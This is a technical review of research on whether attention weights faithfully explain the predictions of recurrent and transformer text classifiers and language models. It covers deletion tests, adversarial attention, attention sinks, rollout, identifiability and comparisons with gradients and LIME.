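Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a scathing IMDB review that contains the words *what a waste of time*. The model gave it a 1 per cent probability of being positive, and *waste* stood out in the attention weights. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.6 percentage points. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. They found a set that put the attention on *was*, and the probability was still 1 per cent. Judging by the attention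 weights, *waste* would explain the prediction in the first case and *was* in the second, and Jain and Wallace argue that they cannot both be responsible.

The search allowed the output to move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. It measured the distance between the original weights α and the new weights β by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ α_l ln(α_l/m_l) + ½ Σ β_l ln(β_l/m_l), where m_l = ½(α_l + β_l)

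The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. In a two-word text, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37. For many texts in the classification sets, the search found alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum.

No experiment is needed to show that some other set of attention weights would give the same output. A text of T words has T attention weights. To leave the output unchanged, they must sum to 1 and keep Σ α_l W·h_l at the same value. These two equations leave at least T − 2 weights free to vary within limits, which is 177 for an IMDB review of average length. How different the alternatives can be depends on the values of W·h. In the invented review *a wonderful film*, these were 0.1, 3.0 and −0.2. Only *wonderful* favours a positive verdict, and its weight has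 to stay between 0.64 and 0.68 to keep the score at 1.96. If the three values were 2.8, 3.0 and 2.9, every possible set of weights would give a score between 2.8 and 3.0 and a probability between 94 and 95 per cent. Attention could then move from the first word to the second during training, with the hidden states unchanged, and have little effect on the verdict.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that trained LSTM classifiers resemble the second case. They calculated the probability a classifier would give the correct answer if all the attention were on one word, then averaged this over the words. The average was 0.89 on AG News, 0.81 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.71 on SST. The LSTM had spread the evidence through the text, so the typical word's hidden state was enough on its own for the correct prediction.

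The hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the model judged that a patient had diabetes, moving attention to other words changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate the disease, so the model loses its evidence when attention moves away from them.

These experiments measure how much the output depends on the attention weights, not how much it depends on the words. If the hidden state at *was* carries the information that *waste* occurs nearby, the output can stay the same when attention moves to *was* and still rely entirely on *waste*. In that case the original weights would have been on the right word, but finding out whether they were requires changing the text.

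### The objections of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter make two objections to replacing the attention weights. They argue that attention is not independent of the rest of the model, because training adjusts the parameters that produce the weights together with all the others. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without using those parameters, so they did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

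The other objection is that a second explanation does not rule out the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". With 179 weights and one output, many combinations unsurprisingly give the same result. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection too, and argued that if several explanations hold, a model should highlight all of them.

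Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They began by retraining each classifier with uniform weights, on the ground that attention cannot explain much in a model that does equally well without it. They also took the weights that a trained LSTM had computed for each text and fixed them in a simpler classifier that processes every word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detected cases that are right with the share of true cases detected, and have a maximum of 1:

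| Classifier | Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

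On the two news datasets, uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left both datasets out of their later tests. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of them, 20 Newsgroups, so their most striking figure comes from a task that hardly needs attention. But the models with uniform weights were retrained, so this result is about the task rather than the original classifiers.

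In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different starting values to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. On SST, the weights were similar from run to run. In the diabetes dataset, they varied widely on notes for patients without the disease, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. This variation also makes the weights harder to interpret, since equally good models would distribute attention differently over the same note.

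The word-by-word classifier did better on all four datasets with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights capture something about each word's importance that does not depend on the model. The result is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM itself relies on, because the word-by-word classifier is a different model. The weights may also contain some information about the LSTM's prediction, since the LSTM has processed the whole text.

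For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversary, a second LSTM classifier whose training rewarded it for matching the first one's outputs and for having different attention. Its loss on each text was

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b is the base model. TVD is the difference between their outputs. KL is another measure of divergence between two sets of attention weights, and λ sets how much that divergence counts. Unlike the earlier search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for every text.

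Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, the attention of one had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.62 from the base model's, close to the maximum, while its outputs differed by 0.02 on average and its F1 score was 0.905. On SST, too, the attention could move far from the original while the outputs changed little. On diabetes notes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.65 had an F1 score of 0.690, below the score with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that attention can change, but judged that Jain and Wallace's search made this look considerably easier than it is.

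The adversaries' weights guided the word-by-word classifier poorly, except on anaemia notes, where the adversary had stayed closer to the base model. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that the original weights contain something that the adversarial ones lack. The result also supports their opponents, because the IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the base model did, although its weights were worse than uniform ones at picking out informative words. An LSTM can therefore work well with its attention on words that would be nearly useless by themselves. According to *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, training can also produce accurate models of this kind unintentionally, at least on tasks where one segment of the input determines the label. Other researchers have deliberately trained accurate classifiers whose attention weights mislead people about which words the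 classifiers use.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly, so two very different explanations of one decision discredit the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. This is doubtful because equally accurate models can rely on different features. The adversary and the base model might each have attention that is faithful to their own reasoning. Tutek and Šnajder similarly object that we can't tell from a high divergence whether an explanation is misleading or a legitimate alternative. Deleting words from the inputs of both models would have been a more direct test.

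### Removing items in order of attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers after attention, not how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings or topics. Some had attention over all the words, and others had a final attention layer over sentences.

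In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the prediction in about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence did so less often, so the weights carried some information about which sentences mattered. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the prediction, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often point to the same answer.

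They therefore removed items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the model's prediction changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight, and with ranking by weight times gradient. Attention usually required fewer removals than the random order, but often clearly more than the two rankings that used gradients. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

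If the score is Σ α_l W·h_l, its gradient with respect to the attention weight α_l is W·h_l, and multiplying the two gives the contribution α_l W·h_l. Serrano and Smith's models have several classes, so their gradient measures the evidence for the winning class relative to the others, but the principle is the same. Ranking hidden states by contribution often worked slightly better than ranking them by gradient alone, and both worked far better than ranking them by attention weight. Most of the information about which hidden states mattered was therefore in the gradient, which a plot of attention weights doesn't show.

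No ranking gave short explanations for the recurrent models. With attention over single words, the prediction often changed only after a large fraction of the hundreds of hidden states were removed, and in several cases the median was nearly all of them. One or two highlighted words could not have been the whole reason for such a prediction.

### Encoders and tasks

Serrano and Smith traced the need for so many removals to the encoder. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each hidden state covers only a few neighbouring words, predictions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after even fewer. On Amazon reviews, even with the worst of the four rankings, more than half of the words had to be removed in only 12.4 per cent of cases. Attention also ranked words about as well as gradients did in these models, or better, which fits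 the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the task matters as well. In classifying a single text, the score of a hidden state depends only on that state and on fixed parameters. They call the result a gate and say that it does not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. With two texts, the scores for one also depend on the other, and here they consider attention interpretable. Their main evidence is the damage done by uniform weights, in percentage points of accuracy or, for translation, in BLEU:

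| Task | Normal score | Change, uniform in training and use | Change, uniform in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

In the two IMDB columns, a classifier retrained with uniform weights scored less than a point below the original, which was trained with attention. The original lost over six points when Vashishth and colleagues removed its learned weights, so it had come to depend on weights that the task did not require.

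The large losses in accuracy on paired texts do not establish that the weights mark the important words. In the inference models, the final layer receives a weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, and the hypothesis affects the output only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove the hypothesis's effect, and the remaining accuracy of 33.9 per cent is about what guessing among three labels would give. A network can depend on its attention layer to pass information even if the size of each weight does not match the importance of a word. Jain and Wallace also found the correlations no higher for paired texts than for single ones, which supports the same conclusion.

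Attention weights don't reliably explain a translation system's output either. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a system that translated the German word *verfügbar* as *accessible*. The system still produced *accessible* when the researchers gave *verfügbar* no attention and put most of the attention on *alle* ("all").

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to a prediction. On IMDB, they said yes for 84 per cent of reviews. With shuffled weights, they said yes for only 12 per cent, but the model's accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 per cent. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, shuffling reduced accuracy to 24 per cent. The IMDB weights were therefore highly plausible to people but had little influence on the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn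 about this combination, giving the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

Vashishth and colleagues found a different pattern in transformers, where altering the weights did substantial damage on single texts as well.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

If the trouble comes from an encoder that spreads evidence across the text, one remedy is to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding:

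L_tying = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version they masked some words and trained the encoder to predict them from the rest, which also encourages it to preserve information about individual words.

With the penalty, the average probability when the model attended to a single word fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST. Most words became nearly neutral. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score on IMDB by 43 points, compared with 13 for the ordinary model. The penalty reduced performance only slightly, from a score of 88.3 to 87.1.

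These models depend more on their attention weights, which Tutek and Šnajder count in favour of interpretability because fewer sets of weights can produce the same prediction. But they define faithful attention as attention to the words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility, and they did not delete words to test whether the weights now matched the words' effects. The gains were also inconsistent in LSTMs with two or three layers. Without the penalty, the predictions of these networks barely depended on their attention weights. With three layers, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 1.4 points on IMDB and had no effect on 20 Newsgroups.

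Tutek and Šnajder also found that, with one common form of attention, the weights always ended up uniform until they drew the starting values of one parameter vector from a wider distribution. The same design then learned weights that looked sensible. A flat attention curve during training can therefore result from the layer's starting values.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a score s for each word in the vocabulary, which does not depend on context. The context vector becomes c = Σ α_i s_i h_i. They then deleted words from the text itself, in order of importance, until the verdict changed. The table gives the average percentage of words deleted, with and without the simplest version of the new score, over five datasets and two forms of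 attention. Lower figures are better:

| Encoder | By attention, without s | By attention, with s | By attention × gradient, without s | By attention × gradient, with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 46 | 52 | 29 |
| LSTM | 56 | 48 | 44 | 20 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 57 | 45 | 43 | 16 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 47 | 27 | 16 |
| Word by word | 41 | 43 | 17 | 15 |

The large gains are in the last column. Raw attention weights improved modestly for three encoders and became slightly worse for the other two. On a test that deleted only the top word, raw attention became worse on average. The deletion changed 7.3 per cent of verdicts, down from 8.4, with one form of attention, and 4.3 per cent, down from 5.4, with the other. This makes sense given the formula, because the gradient with respect to α_i includes s_i, so attention times gradient takes the new score into account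 and the weight alone does not. The method made contributions easier to use as explanations but did much less for the attention weights.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should try to repair attention as an explanation of predictions. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and deletion, exist for that goal. They cover the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Gradients also take little compute. Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers test attention by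 comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

The results of Chrysostomou and Aletras allow a rough check on ordinary classifiers without the added score. Averaged over their five datasets and two forms of attention, LSTM classifiers changed their prediction after losing 33 per cent of the words when words were removed in order of integrated gradients, 41 per cent for gradient times input, 42 per cent for leave-one-out scores and 56 per cent for attention. For BERT, leave-one-out scores did best, at about 44 per cent, but gradient times input needed 73 per cent, which is worse than the 59 per cent for attention. These results support the advice to prefer saliency methods for recurrent classifiers, but some saliency methods can do worse than attention.

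Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits, since deletion creates unusual inputs, some methods are unreliable, and a list of scores for single words can hardly convey how a nonlinear network combined the words. They also accept that studying what attention does inside a network is worthwhile in itself. Bibal and colleagues defend continued work on attention as explanation because models learn the weights anyway, and it would be convenient to need no other tool.

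Bastings and Filippova also report a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can intervene on it while keeping everything else in the network the same. This seems too strong for one-layer classifiers. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed, and an intervention on attention is supposed to change the later parts of the calculation. The problem does arise when someone intervenes on the words instead, because changing a word usually changes its hidden state, its neighbours' hidden states and the attention weights all at once.

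### Faithful, plausible or good enough

The two sides reached fairly similar conclusions about recurrent classifiers. The learned weights are not arbitrary, but a high weight is only weak evidence that a word matters, because the encoder spreads information between positions and the weight omits W·h. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the low correlations and found adversaries of their own. They say that, given these results, anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

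The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers ask only for a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much like the reasons people give for their own past actions. By that definition, finding a second set of weights doesn't invalidate the first, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If an explanation has to identify the inputs responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it is relevant to test whether very different weights can accompany the same prediction. Only this stricter definition helps determine whether a model relies on a word.

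Jacovi and Goldberg think that even the stricter sense should be a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the calculation it describes, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts their graded view. By this standard, attention is most faithful on the hospital notes that indicate diabetes, where moving it changes the prediction. It is least faithful on the posts about hockey and baseball, where its ranking of the words matches the effects of deleting them little better than chance.

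## Why attention weight and effect come apart in transformers

In a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer, each attention weight multiplies one hidden state in a single sum. BERT-base has 144 heads in 12 layers, and from the second layer on, each head weights vectors that earlier layers have changed. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and found conflicting views on whether attention gives faithful interpretations. Attention weights are hard to interpret partly because a weight can differ from its effect for several unrelated reasons, and correcting for one usually leaves the others in place.

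### Short value vectors

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it for position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where x_j is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and f(x_j) is the same vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A large weight on a short f(x) adds little to the sum. They therefore measured ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector, which is the same correction that Kiela and colleagues made for word tables.

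They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had already found that BERT puts large weights on the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages and has no content of its own, and that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. This is because the separator's vector tended to be short where its weight was high, so its contribution, measured by ‖αf(x)‖, was small. The rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

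Words that were rarer in BERT's training data tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). A plot of the weights would therefore not show that common words contribute less than rare ones to the output of BERT's heads.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation system and matched each English word to the German word with either the highest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with lengths. Two programs built for alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Lengths matched the human alignments better than weights did, but those alignments record which words correspond, and the network may not have used exactly those words. Length, like the kind-of-input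 weights, also doesn't measure direction.

### Attention sinks

The separator token is an attention sink. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. One reason sinks form is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head cannot give every position a weight of 0 when none is relevant.

Suppose ten words all have an attention score of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to its output, useful or not. If another token is added with a score of 5, it gets 94 per cent of the attention and each word gets 0.6 per cent. If the value vector of this token, called a sink, is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 6 per cent of what it was, so the high weight on the sink means that the head is almost switched off.

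Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this account by training small language models with different kinds of attention. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average. One variant gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so weight on it added nothing to the output. Others replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, some requiring the weights to sum to 1 and some not.

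| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key of zero value | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights sum to 1 | 30.2 | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 0.4 | 3.70 |

In the second variant, 73 per cent of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. The results fit well with the explanation that heads put spare weight where it has the least effect, and that the need for such a place largely disappears when the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Removing this constraint in models with a billion parameters also cut the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

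Which token comes first hardly affects whether an attention sink forms there. When Gu and colleagues put a random token at the start of every training text, 27 per cent of heads still had a sink at that position. But a model can depend on having a sink, even on a token that carries no information about the text. In a variant trained with a special sink token at the start, removing that token afterwards made performance significantly worse.

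Sinks make changes in attention during training harder to interpret. In the ordinary 20,000-step run, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. If a sink takes 80 per cent of a head's attention, a word's weight of 0.4 drops to 0.08, even if its score relative to the other words is unchanged. The head then adds less of that word to its output, unless the value vectors grow to compensate. But every word's weight falls by the same proportion, so the drop doesn't show that the model has come to prefer other words. Training settings also affect how many heads have a sink. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, raised the share from 18 to 41 per cent, while the loss rose from 3.73 to 3.80.

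Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that training produces so many inactive heads because sinks limit mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too alike to be useful. To test this, they changed one word of a text, such as *greatest* to *best*, and recorded how far the change spread through the vectors of Gemma 7B, a Google language model. It spread much further when they removed the start token that serves as the sink. However, a text without a start token may be an unusual input for Gemma, which could account for some of the difference. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and they found strong sinks in about 80 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly available models at the time.

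One head in Gemma's first layer shows the on-off pattern clearly. It puts its attention weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector, and the start token has the shortest.

An attention sink can also distort an average. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the average attention between tokens a fixed distance apart in several language models. This average fell steeply up to a distance of about 50 tokens and then levelled off. At a distance of 100, the average in LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to 3.7 times its value at a distance of 5, because some of the sampled pairs included the first token. They left that distance out of their analysis.

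### Mixing and the residual path

After the first layer, the vector at the position of *film* also contains information about other words, so a second-layer attention weight on that position is a weight on the mixture. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of *film* puts 0.8 of its attention on *wonderful* and 0.2 on itself, and that in layer 2 the last position puts 0.9 of its attention on *film*. If information moved only through attention, 0.72 of the last position's new vector would come from *wonderful* and 0.18 from *film*, although a plot of the second layer's weights would show *film* as by far the most important word.

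Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, carries out this multiplication for all positions and layers. It also has to account for the residual path, which carries each vector past the attention step. Rollout usually assumes that this vector and the attention output contribute equally. Under this assumption, the share of *wonderful* in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the layer 1 vector at *film*, and from 0.72 to 0.18 in the final vector. The share of *film* in the final vector rises to 0.27, which is now larger than that of *wonderful*.

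The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal halves. If the incoming vector is 10 units long and the attention step adds a vector of length 1, attention supplies about 9 per cent of the combined length, so a position with a weight of 0.9 supplies only about 8 per cent. Rollout also leaves out the lengths of the value vectors and the feed-forward layers that transform each position's vector between attention steps. These omissions may be why You and colleagues found almost no correlation between rollout and deletion scores in BERT.

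In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how much BERT mixes information between positions. They used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to later vectors. The contribution of the word at a vector's own position fell steadily with depth but usually remained larger than that of any other word, and most of the rest came from nearby words. Treating a late-layer weight as a weight on the word at that position is therefore often partly right, although these estimates share the weaknesses of gradients.

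### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can give a head the same output. In the one-layer classifiers, many sets of weights gave the same score because each position contributed only one number to it.

BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, which leaves less freedom, but a long text has more than 64 tokens. Let A be the matrix of attention weights and T the matrix of transformed value vectors, with one row per token. The head's output is AT. If a matrix Ã satisfies ÃT = 0, then

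(A + Ã)T = AT

and the two sets of weights have exactly the same effect on everything that follows. For a text of n tokens, each row of Ã can vary in at least n − 64 independent directions, or n − 65 if the new weights must also sum to 1. That is 63 directions for a text of 128 tokens. The new weights must not be negative either. Softmax weights are always above 0, so there is some room for change, but very little if nearly all the attention is on one token.

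This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's, whose alternative weights only had to keep the final prediction nearly the same. It also means the weights on a long text can change in some directions during training without affecting the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues subtract from A the part that T cancels and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two declined for longer texts. Effective attention lacked ordinary attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found by measuring vector lengths.

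Effective attention is awkward to interpret because it can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the sum at 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises the more basic objection that alternative weights count only if the head could compute them from its queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to freely chosen weights on similar grounds.

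### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a transformer simple enough to allow explicit formulas. It has one layer and classifies a text from the attention of a special classification token. With a single head, the output is f = W Σ α_t v_t, where v_t is the value vector of word t and W is the output layer. The gradient with respect to the word's embedding is

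∇f = α_t · [W_vᵀWᵀ + (1/√d) · W(v_t − v̄) · W_kᵀq]

Here W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the classification token's query, d is the number of entries in a key, and v̄ is the weighted average of all the value vectors. A slight change in the word's input vector changes its value vector, which gives the first term in the brackets. It also changes the word's key, and so the attention the word receives, which gives the second term. This second effect matters only if the word's value differs from the average.

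The attention weight is a factor of the gradient, as it is with the simple encoder in Jain and Wallace's experiments. But the bracketed term can be positive or negative, and it contains W, which an attention plot doesn't show.

They also worked out what LIME gives for this model. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, and each word's coefficient is its score. For long texts without repeated words, the coefficient is approximately

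β_t ≈ (3/2) · W(α_t v_t − α′_t v′_t)

where α′_t and v′_t are the weight and value that the placeholder would have in the same position of a text made up of placeholders. LIME thus compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's. Suppose the placeholder contributes nothing. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a W·v of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.45, and a word with a weight of 0.2 and a W·v of −3 gets −0.9. Attention ranks the first word three times as high as the second, while LIME gives the second a score twice as large and of the opposite sign.

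Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights. That seems right for their model, since both methods account for the output layer. But the model has no residual path, second layer or feed-forward step, so the formulas do not cover mixing or show which score would best predict the effect of deleting a word in a full-sized network.

Wen and colleagues showed theoretically that a transformer can recognise nested brackets with high accuracy even when a layer's attention is nearly random. In Sharma and colleagues' trained bracket models, however, attention picked out the matching bracket almost perfectly. Evidently the task alone does not determine whether attention weights are informative.

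### Two scores per word

Many explanation methods give each word one score and imply that removing the word would change the output by that amount. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot work this way, apart from trivial cases. An additive model has the form

F = b + Σ w(t_i)

so if *perfect* has a score of 1.5 and b is 0, one, two and three copies of the word give 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. In a transformer without position information, the copies all have the same value vector. The attention weights sum to 1, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output is the same for any number of copies. Further layers do not help, because each of them again receives identical vectors.

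Real transformers have position information, and most also receive a start token. If the start token has the same attention score as *perfect*, then one, two and three copies of *perfect* get 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the attention. This share gives the network some information about the number of copies, though it levels off as copies are added. Leemann and colleagues therefore checked the result by experiment. They generated texts from ten words with known scores, drew the labels from an additive model and trained ordinary transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on them. As *perfect* was repeated more times, the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks followed the additive model's rising line fairly well.

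Their alternative gives each word two scores, a value v and an importance s:

F = Σ α_i v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

The two-score model has the same form as the one-line attention classifier, with v in place of W·h, but it gives each word the same value and importance in every text. The researchers fit it to a trained transformer's outputs without using the transformer's actual attention weights. In a film review, *the* might have a positive value and a very low importance, so it affects the output only when the text contains little else. When the researchers removed up to ten random words from a text, the two-score model predicted the new output with up to 70 per cent less error than the next best method.

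On film reviews, the value scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the scores of a simple word-counting classifier, compared with 0.34 for the importance scores. The importance score is more similar to an attention weight than the value score is, and on its own it doesn't indicate whether a word counts as praise or complaint.

### Attention and gradients in language models

*ICE* tested both kinds of score on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, it kept only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much of the original prediction remained. It repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so picking tokens at random would give about 50 per cent. A second version replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of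 deleting them.

The table gives win rates in per cent for some of the models on film reviews (IMDB), sentence inference (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News):

| Model and dataset | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDB | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2, e-SNLI | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
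| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek, AG News | 49.4 | 46.7 | 39.1 |

With deletion, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, 14 of them using gradients and 4 using attention. Half of the 18 were between 45 and 50 per cent, close enough to chance that sampling error could explain them. The worst cases are harder to attribute to chance. For the review *gorgeous, witty, seductive*, the word *a* had the highest gradient score in Llama 3.1.

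Attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 direct comparisons under deletion. This changes how to read older experiments that judged attention by its agreement with gradients, because when the two disagree in a language model, the gradient may well be wrong. Leemann and colleagues also found that gradients performed poorly in transformers. On a deletion test in which lower is better, plain gradients scored 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.50, while relevance propagation scored 0.04 and SHAP 0.03. Kobayashi and colleagues give one reason. In a sum such as y = Σ αf(x), the gradient with respect to f(x) is α, so, like the raw weight, it does not reflect the size of the vector.

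These results do not make attention the new standard. *ICE* tests whether the chosen tokens are enough to preserve a prediction, but a model may also rely on tokens outside the set. The test averages attention over all layers and heads, so one informative head among hundreds would barely affect the average, and sinks probably make up some of the top 20 per cent of tokens. The choice between deletion and replacement changed Llama 3.2's result on e-SNLI by 44 points, from well above chance to below it.

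The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Across five wordings of the same sentiment question, GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43 to 73 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 52 to 74 per cent, and guessing would give about 50, so some of the win rates show what drives the model's answers when it can barely do the task.

### Moving attention on purpose

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly by adding a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. They chose these tokens because such tokens may help a language model keep track of what came earlier. They then tested whether the models made better use of context.

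With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16 and 24 per cent in very small weights. Applied to a single token, the constant would multiply its weight by up to 7.4, but these tokens are common, and raising many scores at once partly cancels out in softmax.

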